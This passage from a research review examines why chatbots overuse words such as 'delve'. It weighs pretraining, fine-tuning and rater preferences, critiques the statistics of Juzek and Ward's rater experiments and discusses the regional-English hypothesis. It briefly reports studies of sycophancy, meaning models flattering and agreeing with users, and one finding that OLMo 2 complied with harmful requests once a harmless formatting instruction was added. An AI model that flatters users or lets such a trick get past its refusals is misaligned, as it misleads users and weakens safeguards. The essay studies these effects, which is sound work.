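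*AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), from the same research group, reports that base models generally reproduced style better than instruct models in English and Czech tests. It also reports that the shifts differ by model and genre, so there is no single "AI language". This is consistent with the word counts, in which most of the overused expressions were specific to one developer's models.

### How the rival explanations fare

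If the overused words came straight from the pretraining data, they should be common somewhere in it. Besides PubMed, Juzek and Ward searched arXiv abstracts, the Leipzig news collection, and Wikipedia's articles and discussion pages. They report that the 21 words are far more frequent in ChatGPT's output than in any of these sources, except for "boasts" in the news text. They also found no regional variety of English in which the words were especially frequent.

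The search could have missed the right source, but the Llama comparison doesn't depend on guessing it. If Llama's pretraining data had made "nuanced" common in continuations of biomedical abstracts, the base model would have used it often too.

A subtler version of the explanation is probably partly true. A base model can write in many registers, and post-training might merely settle it in one, such as the polished prose of a press release or a grant application. The words would then appear at the normal rate for that register and look excessive only in a journal article. The bunched results for GPT-3.5 would be expected if this were happening. But this does not easily explain the extreme cases, because nobody has identified a kind of human writing in which "delves" is anywhere near as common as in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts.

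Anand and colleagues' results also somewhat weaken explanations based on the prompt or on decoding settings. They still found large differences when both versions received the same raw text, so the instruct models' style does not depend on an explicit request for a genre. They also used the same decoding settings for both versions, and the models sampled words at close to their own probabilities. Always picking the most likely word may have inflated some other results, but it can't explain the differences found here.

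#### The em dash

One explanation for models' overuse of em dashes is that developers want high-quality prose for training, and books and magazines are full of em dashes. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) instead attributes the overuse to markdown, a notation for headings, lists and bold type in plain text. It proposes that training data full of markdown gives a base model a tendency toward em dashes, which RLHF then amplifies.

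*The Last Fingerprint* compared the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B by having each write essays on ten topics. The base model produced four em dashes in 8,186 words, or 0.49 per thousand, and the instruct model produced none in 9,241 words. Post-training also reduced markdown formatting, from 28 instances to 5. The paper concludes that fine-tuning can either amplify or suppress a tendency that the base model already has. That may well be right, but these results give it little support, because an increase would have fit the explanation too.

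The base model's rate also casts doubt on the idea that high-quality prose in the pretraining data causes the overuse of em dashes. Four em dashes are too few for a precise rate, but 0.49 per thousand words is close to the 0.58 that Pew found on webpages from early 2023 and well below the rate of the human writers in Graphite's collection. Llama's base model thus seems to use em dashes about as often as the web in general. Claude Opus 5.5 also almost stopped using em dashes, and surely not because good prose had suddenly disappeared from its pretraining data.

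#### Chatbot text in the pretraining data

Chatbot-written text in pretraining data complicates every comparison with a recent base model. The base model may have learned to overuse some words during pretraining, by learning to predict that text accurately. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* notes that davinci-002 was the last model in its test whose training data contained no text from earlier language models.

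If a base model learns to overuse a word from text written by an older model, comparing it with its instruct version will attribute the overuse to pretraining, even though the word first became frequent through the older model's post-training. This may be why the base models in the study by Juzek, Ming and Hernandez already overused "suggest", though the study's method of choosing words is another possible explanation. The cleanest test would use a base model whose training data ends before ChatGPT's release.

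### Supervised fine-tuning or preference training?

The evidence so far indicates that much of the overuse arises in post-training, but if supervised fine-tuning (SFT) alone produced it, raters might not have contributed.

Most developers publish no versions between the base model and the finished one, but the American institute AllenAI has released versions of its OLMo and Tülu models from after SFT, after DPO and after a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Researchers could have each version write a few thousand abstracts and count "delve" and "crucial" in them. Nobody seems to have published those counts, so the available evidence comes from related measurements.

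The study closest to this question examines single-word answers. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) had 105 models answer 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", with one word. The models often gave the same answer, with "oak" making up 95% of the answers for trees. When told simply to pick a word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. Parikh then gave the prompts to intermediate versions of three open models and checked how often their answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models.

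| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | After final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |

SFT caused the largest increase in all three models. Some of that increase only reflects the base models' difficulty with answering questions at all, so Parikh also compared the probabilities the models gave to a short list of likely answers. The base models already ranked the most common answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the 32B model, SFT did not raise that share but mainly made the model more likely to give the answer it already ranked first.

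By contrast, "serendipity" became a favorite word of OLMo 3.1 32B during SFT, and preference training then made it rarer. When asked for one word, the base version never chose it in 199 attempts. After SFT it was the top answer at 14%, and then it fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after the final stage. Only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples contain it, so SFT can make a word a habit even when few examples include it. One source may be a set of examples that show the model how to use a random-word tool, because "serendipity" is the word this tool returns most often. The evidence is limited, because the two smaller models never chose the word at any stage and a request for one word is very different from a request for an abstract.

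Preference training doesn't always work in that direction. Peng and colleagues tracked the Mandarin construction for "not X, but Y" during the training of open models and found that SFT and preference training both tend to make it more frequent. This is better evidence about prose than Parikh's test because the construction has to occur in full answers. It also means that neither stage accounts for all of the overuse.

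Anand and colleagues also applied their removal method to each stage and took the result as a sign that SFT contributes most. But their figures measure how well the method works on each version, not how strong the style is. Removing the direction from Tülu's SFT version lowered Pangram's detection rate by 51 points for college essays and 56 for short stories, while removing it from the DPO version had no effect on either. Yet the final Tülu model is as easy to detect as any, so the later stages evidently did not remove the style. They may instead have changed how the model represents the style, so that a single direction no longer captures it. OLMo's SFT version does not stand out, and in four of the five genres the removal made its text slightly or clearly easier to detect.

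#### A warning from research on flattery

Researchers have usually blamed preference training for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. Their reasoning closely resembles the argument about "delve": people often prefer sycophantic answers, so training on their preferences should produce sycophantic models. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Don't Blame The Preferences* by running three tests of sycophancy at every training stage of three open models.

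In all nine combinations, the model's score after SFT was already at least 92% of its score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In one test of social flattery, for example, OLMo 3 7B scored 53% as a base model, 84% after SFT and 88% after preference training. Any taste raters have for flattery was not the main cause of the behavior in these models.

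This isn't direct evidence about vocabulary, since a model can flatter someone without using any overused words. But it does show that when a finished model's behavior matches a human preference, it can be misleading to assume that the preference caused the behavior.

Average scores can also hide the effect of a later training stage. In *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, Huang and Cai (2026) studied 741 versions of 30 models and found that most of the models already tended to give way to users before post-training. But post-training mostly determined which questions the finished models gave way on. In models that had gone through SFT, the SFT version predicted some of these questions, and the version after preference training predicted most of them.

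No one has tested whether vocabulary works the same way, but earlier stages could conceivably determine roughly how far a model departs from human word use, while preference training determines which words it favors. That would be consistent with Graphite's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra overuse similar numbers of expressions but share fewer than half of them.

#### Why the stages are hard to separate

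Even a complete set of counts from OLMo or Tülu might not settle whether raters' preferences cause the overuse, because SFT can also pass on those preferences. In rejection sampling, a developer has a model write several answers to each request, scores them with a reward model, and keeps only the best ones as examples for SFT. If the reward model has learned from raters to score answers with "crucial" more highly, the examples will contain more of that word. The count would then rise at the SFT stage even though the raters' choices caused the increase. Example answers written by a finished chat model also pass on habits from that model's own preference training. A rise at the SFT stage is therefore only weak evidence against the rater hypothesis.

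The other problem is that preference training in open models may not involve human raters. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) describes how AllenAI built the preference data for OLMo 2. For each request, the developers collected answers from a pool of 20 language models, and GPT-4o graded them against a written rubric. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and an answer chosen at random from the rest became the rejected one. The resulting 378,341 pairs reflect GPT-4o's judgment of other models' writing.

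Xiao and Aranguri compared OLMo 2 before and after DPO on these pairs and found that it had learned to put section titles in bold and to give longer replies to greetings like "Hi". So preference training can change how a model writes even when people's tastes enter only indirectly, through the models that supply and grade the answers. If an overused word first appeared at this stage in OLMo, that would be evidence about GPT-4o's preferences, which may or may not resemble those of the raters OpenAI employed for ChatGPT.

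Xiao and Aranguri also show how to find the cause of a behavior once we know when in training it appears. They mainly studied a safety failure, in which OLMo 2 complied with some harmful requests if the user added a harmless formatting instruction. They identified the 30,000 preference pairs that seemed most responsible and retrained the model from its SFT version. Removing those pairs made the failure 63% less frequent, and swapping their preferred and rejected answers made it 78% less frequent.

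The same approach could work for vocabulary. Researchers could remove the pairs in which only the preferred answer contains "crucial", repeat the training, and see whether the model still overuses the word. Doing this with OLMo's data would show whether preference pairs cause overuse. To learn whether human raters would produce such pairs, researchers would have to show people the texts and record which ones they choose.

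## What raters chose in experiments

Juzek and Ward have run two experiments that asked people to choose between paired texts. In 2024, participants had no clear preference for abstracts with overused words, but in 2025 a different group slightly preferred them. The words got into the texts in very different ways, which affects how strong a conclusion each result supports.

### Abstracts with and without the 21 words

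For the 2024 experiment, Juzek and Ward took short PubMed abstracts from 2020 and had ChatGPT-3.5 write two new versions of each. For one version, the prompt suggested four of the 21 overused words, chosen at random, and a script made the model revise until the text contained at least three of the 21. For the other, the prompt banned all 21 words and another 21 that Juzek and Ward had found the same way, and the model had to revise until none remained.

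This gave them 200 pairs. In well over half, the version with the banned words used "delve" in its first sentence, as in the abstract on spinal cord injury. Juzek and Ward worried that so many "delves" would give away the purpose of the study, so they used only 15 such pairs and added 15 without an opening "delve". They also made 30 distractor pairs, in which neither version contained any of the banned words, to see how people choose without them.

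Juzek and Ward recruited 201 people in India through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. Each participant saw 20 pairs. Five tested the words, ten were distractors, and the other five were a practice pair and checks of attention and English. After removing careless participants and implausibly fast answers, Juzek and Ward had 607 of about 1,000 possible ratings of the test pairs.

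Participants chose the version without the words slightly more often, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.174). Juzek and Ward then analyzed the two kinds of test pair separately. When an abstract opened with "delve", participants chose the version without the words about 58% of the time, 8.2 percentage points more than for the distractors (p = 0.023). In the other 15 pairs, they leaned towards the version with the words by 1.7 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.651). These percentages assume that the statistical model estimated shares of choices directly. Juzek and Ward call the model logistic, but they interpret its baseline value of 0.500 as an even split, and on a logistic scale 0.500 would mean 62%.

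Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants had become wary of "delve", which people were already discussing online as a sign of ChatGPT. This is plausible because the participants were probably young and interested in technology. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025) also found that frequent users are good at recognizing AI-written text, although its expert participants were mostly editors, writers and proofreaders. The dislike may depend on where the word appears, since one of the pairs without an opening "delve" still has "delving into the intricate mechanisms" in its last sentence.

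The overall result is weak evidence against the rater hypothesis, partly because the experiment was small. If people really choose texts with overused words 52.4% of the time, as they did in the later experiment, a study with 607 ratings would have at most a one-in-five chance of detecting that preference.

Another problem is that ChatGPT had to include certain words in the texts it wrote. If a paper doesn't report that anything exceeded anything else, requiring "surpasses" in its abstract will probably make the abstract worse. A rater could dislike the spinal cord abstract's claim to "surpass previous knowledge" without having any opinion of the verb. Juzek and Ward acknowledge that forcing the words in was a mistake.

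The versions without the 21 words weren't plain either. One of them, about signaling in bacteria, describes "a crucial mechanism" and an "innovative method" that offers "a highly promising strategy". If raters like this kind of vocabulary in general, they had reason to like both versions.

### A score for Llama's words

In 2025, Juzek and Ward changed the design so that no model had to use particular words. They had a model write many versions of each abstract and picked pairs that differed strongly in vocabulary. Randomly chosen pairs would have been ideal, but having people rate the tens of thousands needed would have cost too much.

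GPT-4o reduced 50 PubMed abstracts to lists of keywords, and Llama 3.2-3B Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each list, 25,000 in total. Juzek and Ward kept only those with 90 to 110 words. They then removed any that contained one of the 21 words from 2024, because people might by then react against "delve" and similar words. This left 8,710 abstracts, or about 174 for each original.

To compare the versions, they gave each word a score based on how much more often Llama's instruct model used it than the base model did when both continued PubMed abstracts. If $f_B(w)$ and $f_I(w)$ are the word's frequencies in the base and instruct text, in opm, then the score is

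$$s(w) = \frac{1}{1000}\times\frac{f_I(w)-f_B(w)}{f_B(w)}\times 100.$$

This is the percentage increase divided by 1,000. The score of a text is the sum of the scores of all its words.

In the sentence "Reliance on small samples limits generalizability," the word "reliance" scores 3.19 because its frequency rose from 1.2 to 40.1 opm, an increase of 3,194% (percentages here are calculated from unrounded frequencies). "Generalizability" scores 3.12 because it rose from 2.4 to 78.5 opm, or 3,124%. Most common words barely changed. "Of", for example, rose by only 2% and scores 0.002. If we treat the other four words in the sentence as unchanged, the sentence scores 6.32.

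For each of the 50 originals, Juzek and Ward paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one. They kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences, using a runner-up in two cases to match the lengths. The high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 points and 105 words, and the low-scoring ones averaged 1.7 points and 104 words.

This design is better than the 2024 one because the same model wrote both texts from the same notes and was free to choose its words. But the score depends heavily on a few rare words. "Nuanced" alone scores 8.34, more than the average for an entire high-scoring abstract, although its percentage increase is unreliable. Topic words such as "radar", which scores 2.59, also count. Juzek and Ward point out that such words add noise and make a real preference harder to detect.

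The experiment also can't show whether raters like "delve", "intricate" or "underscores", since Juzek and Ward had removed every abstract containing any of 21 words, including these three. In their discussion, they sometimes overlook this limit. They list 32 words that researchers have described as overused, note that 28 of these also became more frequent between Llama's two versions, and write that their experiment shows evaluators favor these words. But the 32 include all 21 removed words, so only the other 11, such as "crucial" and "pivotal", could have appeared in the texts that people rated.

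### The result and its statistics

Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people through Prolific from countries in the Global South where English is widely used. Each participant saw 20 test pairs and five practice or checking items, and chose the abstract they preferred overall from each pair. The two abstracts appeared side by side in random order.

Participants chose the high-scoring version over the low-scoring one 52.4% of the time (about 2,117 of 4,039 choices). A split this uneven would be unlikely if each choice were independent and equally likely to go either way (chi-square = 9.4, p < 0.01).

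The chi-square test assumes that the ratings are independent, but each participant rated about 19 pairs, and each pair received about 135 ratings. If the high-scoring version of one abstract happened to be clearer, that would shift all of that pair's ratings in its favor, whatever people thought of the words. The 4,039 ratings therefore contain less information than 4,039 independent ones would.

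Juzek and Ward also fitted a mixed model, which is meant to allow for differences between pairs and between people. It estimated the share of high-scoring choices at 0.524. The reported z value of 33.20 (p < 0.001) comes from comparing this share with zero, so it shows only that people sometimes chose the high-scoring version. A test for preference would compare the share with 0.5, which is what we would expect if people had no preference.

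Juzek and Ward don't report that comparison, but a rough version follows from their published numbers. A z value is an estimate divided by its standard error, so the standard error must be about 0.524 / 33.20 = 0.016. The estimate is therefore only

$$\frac{0.524-0.5}{0.016} \approx 1.5$$

standard errors above an even split. The corresponding p value is about 0.13, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 55%. By this calculation, the mixed model does not rule out that people have no preference at all.

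The two tests disagree mainly because preferences vary so much between pairs. The model's estimate of this variance is 0.006, which corresponds to a standard deviation of almost 8 percentage points. Juzek and Ward describe the variance as low, but the standard deviation is about three times the average preference of 2.4 points. If preferences followed a bell curve with that spread, people would favor the low-scoring version in nearly four out of ten pairs.

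The model's estimate of how much people differed, a variance of 0.104, is harder to interpret. With the 213 remaining participants, that variance alone would produce a standard error of about 0.022, larger than the 0.016 implied for the whole estimate. The software may not have treated repeated ratings by the same person as intended. If people did differ this much, the result would be only about one standard error above an even split.

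The chi-square result is reasonable evidence that these participants preferred the high-scoring versions of these 30 abstracts. But the hypothesis is about words in general, so we also need to know whether the preference would hold for other abstracts. The evidence for that is much weaker, though it still points in the expected direction.

#### The pairs with "nuanced"

Juzek and Ward noticed that participants chose the high-scoring abstract less often when it contained "nuanced". They chose it in 46.6% of their ratings of those pairs, compared with 54.5% for the rest. The overall average implies that about eight of the 30 pairs had the word in the high-scoring abstract.

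Participants may have recognized "nuanced" as a chatbot word, as they perhaps did with "delve". If so, the preference for less conspicuous words could be higher than 52.4%. If the remaining pairs vary as much as the full set, the 54.5% for those pairs would be about 2.4 standard errors above an even split. But Juzek and Ward did not plan to split the pairs this way, and removing pairs that went against a hypothesis always makes the rest look more favorable to it. They say the explanation needs more data.

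The pairs with "nuanced" also had the largest differences in score. If raters liked higher-scoring texts more, these pairs should have produced the strongest preference for the high-scoring version, but they produced the opposite. The score measures how much Llama's vocabulary changed, and a large change in a word's frequency apparently doesn't mean that people like the word.

#### Exclusions and other differences in style

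Juzek and Ward excluded 187 of the 400 participants, or 46.8%. Of these, 158 failed the attention checks, which were instructions within a text to click the left button. Another 11 completed too few items, and 18 answered too quickly too often. Juzek and Ward cite earlier online studies with similar exclusion rates, and people who click at random would only have pulled the result towards 50%. But some of those excluded may have been skimming, and Juzek and Ward think real raters come to rely on certain words because they skim in a hurry. Excluding skimmers may make the experiment underestimate real raters' preference for these words, unless developers screen their raters just as strictly.

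The high-scoring abstracts may also have differed in more than individual words. "Firstly" scores 4.79 and "secondly" 1.60, so an abstract that numbers its points would easily reach a high total. Raters could then prefer it because it is easier to follow. Similarly, "generalizability" may come with a sentence about a study's limits, which a careful reader might appreciate. Juzek and Ward looked through the pairs and saw no clear pattern of this kind, but they can't rule it out.

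An experiment in which human raters compared texts that differ by only one word, such as "explores" in place of "delves into", would avoid most of the problems in both of Juzek and Ward's studies. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) uses a similar method to test models that judge research proposals. It presents the same proposal in different styles and finds that the models respond to style as well as content.

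Nobody appears to have repeated or published a reply to either experiment. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (Juzek, 2026) extends the search for overused words beyond English and discusses preference training as a possible cause, but includes no new ratings. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) examines a related question in 124,000 reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, but conference reviewers judge whole papers rather than choosing between two versions of the same text.

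Later work has sometimes described the evidence as stronger than it is. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) credits Juzek and Ward with concluding that preference training is the most likely source of words like "delve". But Juzek and Ward called their evidence mixed in 2024, and in 2025 they wrote that researchers still had to investigate other possible causes.

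### Words as a sign of quality

If raters do prefer certain words, the task may be part of the reason. A rater choosing between two long answers on an unfamiliar subject can check the content, which is slow, or judge by how the answers sound. Juzek and Ward suggest that raters under time pressure take some words as a sign of quality. Judging by fluency used to be a sensible shortcut, because people who wrote fluently about a subject often knew something about it. It is much less reliable for chatbots, which can write fluently about anything.

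Neither experiment tests this explanation, because neither compared hurried raters with unhurried ones. Participants in both earned about $15 an hour. Juzek and Ward note that it would be unethical to recreate the stress and low pay that some real raters have reported, but a study could still randomly assign participants to shorter or longer time limits. Having time to read properly should weaken the preference if raters use the words as a shortcut, but make little difference if they just enjoy formal vocabulary.

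#### Raters who overlook false answers

The best evidence that raters rely on surface features comes from *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023), which didn't examine vocabulary. Wu and Aji had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways. Some answers were correct, some contained factual errors, and others had mistakes typical of people learning English. Each kind came in versions of about 100 and 50 words. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 hadn't made the errors they asked for.

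Next, 377 online workers in the United States compared answers side by side. They had to wait at least 20 seconds before submitting a choice. A second group, 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, rated a sample of 200 comparisons.

Wu and Aji summarized the choices with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two kinds of answer have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of the first against the second is

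$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}},$$

where a win counts as 1 and a tie as one half. The table shows some of the ratings. All the answers had about 100 words except those in the last row.

| Kind of answer | Online workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| Correct, with spelling mistakes | 1041 | 1138 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
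| Correct, with grammar mistakes | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

The major errors were obvious. One answer on dealing with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. Yet the online workers rated such answers slightly above correct ones with poor grammar, and well above correct ones half as long. The formula gives an answer with several major errors an expected score of 58% against a short correct one when these workers judge, but 31% when the experts do.

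This supports part of Juzek and Ward's explanation. Ordinary raters often don't check what a text claims, even when they have to wait before answering, so features such as length can determine which text they choose. Length can't explain the 2025 result, because Juzek and Ward matched the texts in each pair for length.

Other results in the same study make it less clear that such raters would respond to single words. The online workers were indecisive about nearly everything, and their agreement with the experts was barely above chance. When Wu and Aji asked raters to judge an answer's language separately from its accuracy and helpfulness, both groups had trouble noticing spelling and grammar mistakes. Raters who overlook misspelled words may also overlook a word like "pivotal". But a preference that raters barely notice would be about as small as the one Juzek and Ward report.

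#### Preferences for a less personal tone

Another possibility is that raters like formal writing in general and that the overused words come along with it. Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, studied preferences about tone in more than 400,000 examples from existing datasets. They measured how much an answer sounds like a person speaking by having GPT-2, an older language model, calculate how probable its first 300 characters are after different openings. If $s$ is the text, the score is

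$$T(s) = \log\frac{P(\text{“He said” or “She said”} + s)}{P(\text{“It said”} + s)}.$$

A greeting such as "Hello!" gets a positive score, and a piece of computer code gets a negative one.

In all five preference datasets studied, the preferred answers scored lower on human-likeness on average than the rejected ones. The difference was largest, at 4%, in PRISM, which contains the choices of 1,500 people from 75 countries. The preference in PRISM did not vary significantly with participants' race, gender, age or experience with language models. For greetings, the preferred answers sounded slightly more human, but the difference was not significant.

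Low scores also correlated with analytic language and longer words. Words like "intricate" and "generalizability" roughly fit this style, so a preference for impersonal answers could favor them even if raters never noticed them. Such a preference would also explain why a model might start using a set of formal words together.

The link is indirect, however. "Human-like" refers to a conversational tone, and a scientific abstract written by a person would presumably get a low score too. Many of the rejected answers also opened with a phrase like "No problem, I can help you with that!", while the preferred ones went straight to the point. Since the score covers only the first 300 characters, such openings can affect it strongly. Raters may have wanted less chatter, without caring whether the rest of the answer used "important" or "crucial". One of the five datasets, UltraFeedback, contains ratings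 from AI models, so it can't show what people prefer.

Cheng and colleagues also tested their finding with new raters. They used DPO to train a Llama model on 500 pairs in which the preferred answer was the less human-like one. Raters then compared its answers with those of the original model on 500 requests where the two clearly differed in tone. They preferred the new model's answer for 40% of the requests and the original's for 36%, not a statistically significant difference. Those who preferred the new model often called its answers more concise or more informative, while those who preferred the original called it friendly and engaging.

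## Who the raters are and which English they favour

For their 2025 experiment, Juzek and Ward recruited 90% of the participants from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia, because developers often hire raters in the Global South. Where raters live could matter because, if "delve" is an ordinary word in their own English, they may see nothing odd in an answer that contains it, or may even prefer that answer. Users in London or New York would then get a chatbot whose vocabulary reflects the raters' English rather than their own.

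### Three versions of the regional hypothesis

The Guardian journalist Alex Hern made this explanation widely known in April 2024. He wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in English from England or the United States, and that workers who trained the models supplied examples in their own English. He described the result as "an AI system that writes slightly like an African", in a passage quoted by Ugwuanyi (2026) in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*.

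In that passage the workers write examples, so the word would enter the model through SFT. Willison, in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, instead summarizes Hern's idea as one about RLHF, in which workers compare answers and vote for the best. ayjay (2025), in *Why Does A.I. Write Like … That?*, quotes an essay that leaves out the workers and says Nigerian usage spreads because models train on nearly the whole internet.

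These versions predict different things. If the word came from Nigerian websites, base models should already overuse it, but comparisons of base and instruct models are evidence against that for most of the words. If it came from example answers, the finished model should use it about as often as the people who wrote them, because SFT trains a model to match its examples. Only the rater version allows a small regional difference to become a very large one, since a preference label sets no limit on how often the word should appear.

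### The dispute over Paul Graham's remark

Hern was writing days after an argument on X about the word "delve". The investor Paul Graham had posted that an email proposing a project to him used the word, which he took as a sign that ChatGPT wrote it. According to TheCable (2024), a Nigerian news site, he also objected to "burgeoning" and claimed that people use such words only in writing, when they are trying to seem clever.

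Many Nigerians replied that they used such words all the time. One said "delve" was "normal regular parlance" in Nigeria and many other places, and another wrote that most Nigerians had learned these words at school. The novelist Elnathan John called Graham's remark dangerous and colonial. He recalled that teachers had flogged many Nigerian children for speaking their own languages, and said that people in the West still made Nigerians prove their knowledge repeatedly.

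Some of the people who replied had already had trouble with such accusations. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, quotes the journalist Ruona Meyer, whose brother was facing accusations of using ChatGPT in his postgraduate assignments. A detector flagged even a paragraph he had written on the spot in class. Another woman said she had watered down the writing in her thesis to get it past a detector. The head of one company announced that she was rejecting all content with words such as "delve", "robust" or "safeguard".

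Ugwuanyi, a Nigerian linguist, thinks Hern's explanation made this worse. Hern had called it "the final indignity" that if chatbots sound African, then Africans sound like chatbots. Hern seems to have meant this as sympathy, but Ugwuanyi objects that the claim behind the phrase is false, and that the phrase implies any resemblance between African English and chatbot English is shameful.

The replies are good evidence that many educated Nigerians don't find "delve" foreign or pretentious. But they came from people whom Graham's post had annoyed, and we can't learn from them how often Nigerians write the word or whether any Nigerians were rating answers for OpenAI.

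### What developers have disclosed about raters

The most detailed public information about raters concerns InstructGPT, the direct predecessor of ChatGPT. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), OpenAI hired 40 contractors for it through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labeling company Scale AI. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports the results of a voluntary survey that 19 of its contractors answered.

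The nationality percentages fit 18 answers: four Filipinos, four Bangladeshis, three Americans, and one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. Fourteen of the 19 were under 35, and 17 had a university degree.

Only one of the people who gave a nationality was African, and none were Nigerian or Kenyan. More than half of the team didn't answer, so it could have included some Nigerians, but probably not many. If eight of the 40 had been Nigerian, and the 18 who answered were a random sample of the team, the chance that none of the eight answered would be about 0.4%. With four Nigerians, it would be about 8%. But people who answer voluntary surveys are not a random sample, and OpenAI may have hired different people for ChatGPT. Juzek and Ward point out that nobody outside the companies knows who those raters were.

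OpenAI chose InstructGPT's raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers. Candidates ranked several answers to the same request, and OpenAI checked how often they agreed with the researchers, with a rough cutoff of 75%. Candidates also wrote sample answers, which had to score about six out of seven. Someone whose idea of good writing differed sharply from the researchers' would have been less likely to get the job. If the raters did favor certain formal words, the researchers in San Francisco may well have liked them too, or at least not minded them.

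Even within OpenAI, the raters changed from project to project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), which covers an earlier project on summarizing texts, reports a survey of 21 raters who were more likely to be white and American. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) notes that little information is available about who did the rating for most other preference datasets.

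#### The workers in Kenya

People who connect ChatGPT's vocabulary with Africa often have a TIME magazine story in mind. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) revealed that OpenAI had sent tens of thousands of passages to the outsourcing firm Sama in Kenya. Around three dozen people in three teams labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. Three of the workers said they had to get through 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama put the number at 70.

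OpenAI used their labels to train a detector for toxic text, which it built into ChatGPT and could also use to clean training data. The article doesn't describe workers choosing the better of two answers or writing examples for the model to imitate. Labelling a passage as violent doesn't show whether the worker prefers "delves" to "explores". The work was also done in Kenya, while Hern's claim was about Nigerian English.

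Juzek and Ward cite the TIME story among their sources for the claim that developers often recruit raters in the Global South. The story shows that OpenAI outsourced work on ChatGPT to Africa, but it is not evidence that African raters worked for OpenAI. They may have done so through other partners, since Perrigo says OpenAI doesn't name the companies it outsources to.

#### Newer job advertisements

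Later reporting gives better evidence that people in Africa now do language work for AI companies. Pulitzer Center's *Fuelling the AGI Hype* (2025) describes hundreds and sometimes thousands of LinkedIn advertisements for "AI tutors" in South Africa. Arends and Cleary looked at more than 5,770 postings from the recruiting platform Mindrift, some of them for freelance English editors and proofreaders.

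The number of postings is a poor guide to the number of jobs, because Mindrift reused only 238 titles across all 5,770. It's also unclear from the titles whether a tutor would rate answers, write them or correct them. And advertisements from 2025 can't explain a pattern that was already present in ChatGPT's writing in 2023. They do suggest that some of the people who now shape models' English may be professional editors.

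### Is "delve" more common in some countries?

Juzek and Ward looked for the 21 overused words from PubMed in the International Corpus of English (ICE), which has separate collections for different national varieties. They found no variety in which the words were especially common, and concluded that their initial analysis did not support Hern's hypothesis.

The test has limited power to detect differences in rare words, because most of the national collections contain only about one million words. In 2020, 11 of the 21 words had a frequency below 1 opm in PubMed. A word with a normal rate of 0.5 opm would occur an average of 0.5 times in each collection, and the chance of finding none is $e^{-0.5}$, or about 61%. If Nigerians used the word twice as often as Americans, the expected numbers would be 1 and 0.5, and the Nigerian collection would contain more occurrences than the American one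 only about 47% of the time. To detect such a difference reliably, researchers would need nearly 50 million words from each country, and more if the word tends to cluster in a few texts.

ICE can still rule out very large differences. If people in some country used "delves" nearly as often as ChatGPT-3.5 did, at 183 opm, even a million-word collection would probably contain dozens of examples. This is a problem for the version of the hypothesis in which workers passed the word on by writing example answers, since they would have had to use it nearly as often as the model does. It is a weaker objection to the version with raters, which needs only a small regional difference.

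Ugwuanyi used a much larger collection, the News on the Web (NOW) corpus. Across all countries, "delve into" stayed between 1.47 and 1.69 occurrences per million words from 2018 to 2022, then jumped to 4.68 in 2023 and 4.38 in 2024. The highest rates were in several Asian varieties, including Malaysian, Hong Kong and Indian English, rather than in Nigerian or Ghanaian English.

This is the best evidence against the idea that "delve" is a distinctively African word. It doesn't quite refute Hern, who compared Nigeria with England and the United States. Nigerian newspapers could use "delve" less than Malaysian ones and still use it more than American ones, and Ugwuanyi gives no figures by country that would show whether this is so. Hern was also writing about business English, while NOW contains news. If the comparison between countries includes articles from 2023 onward, it partly measures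 how much journalists in each country use chatbots. Figures for each country from before November 2022 would help a good deal and be easy to publish.

#### An Asian version

An Asian version of the hypothesis fits the sources better than the African one. Eight of the 18 InstructGPT contractors who gave a nationality came from the Philippines or Bangladesh, and the countries where Ugwuanyi says "delve into" is used most are all in Asia. But he doesn't report rates for the Philippines or Bangladesh, and Filipino English and Indian English have quite different histories.

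Participants in the 2024 rating experiment disliked an opening "delve", although they all lived in India, where "delve into" is relatively common in the news. This is also hard to reconcile with the idea that people prefer a word because their compatriots use it often. Raters in 2022 may have reacted differently, because they could not yet have been wary of "delve" as a chatbot word. Neither rating experiment included a comparison group from Britain or the United States.

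### Dialect or formal English?

Under the regional hypothesis, "delve" is part of a dialect, as "wee" is part of Scottish English. "Delve" may instead belong to a formal register that educated people in many countries use.

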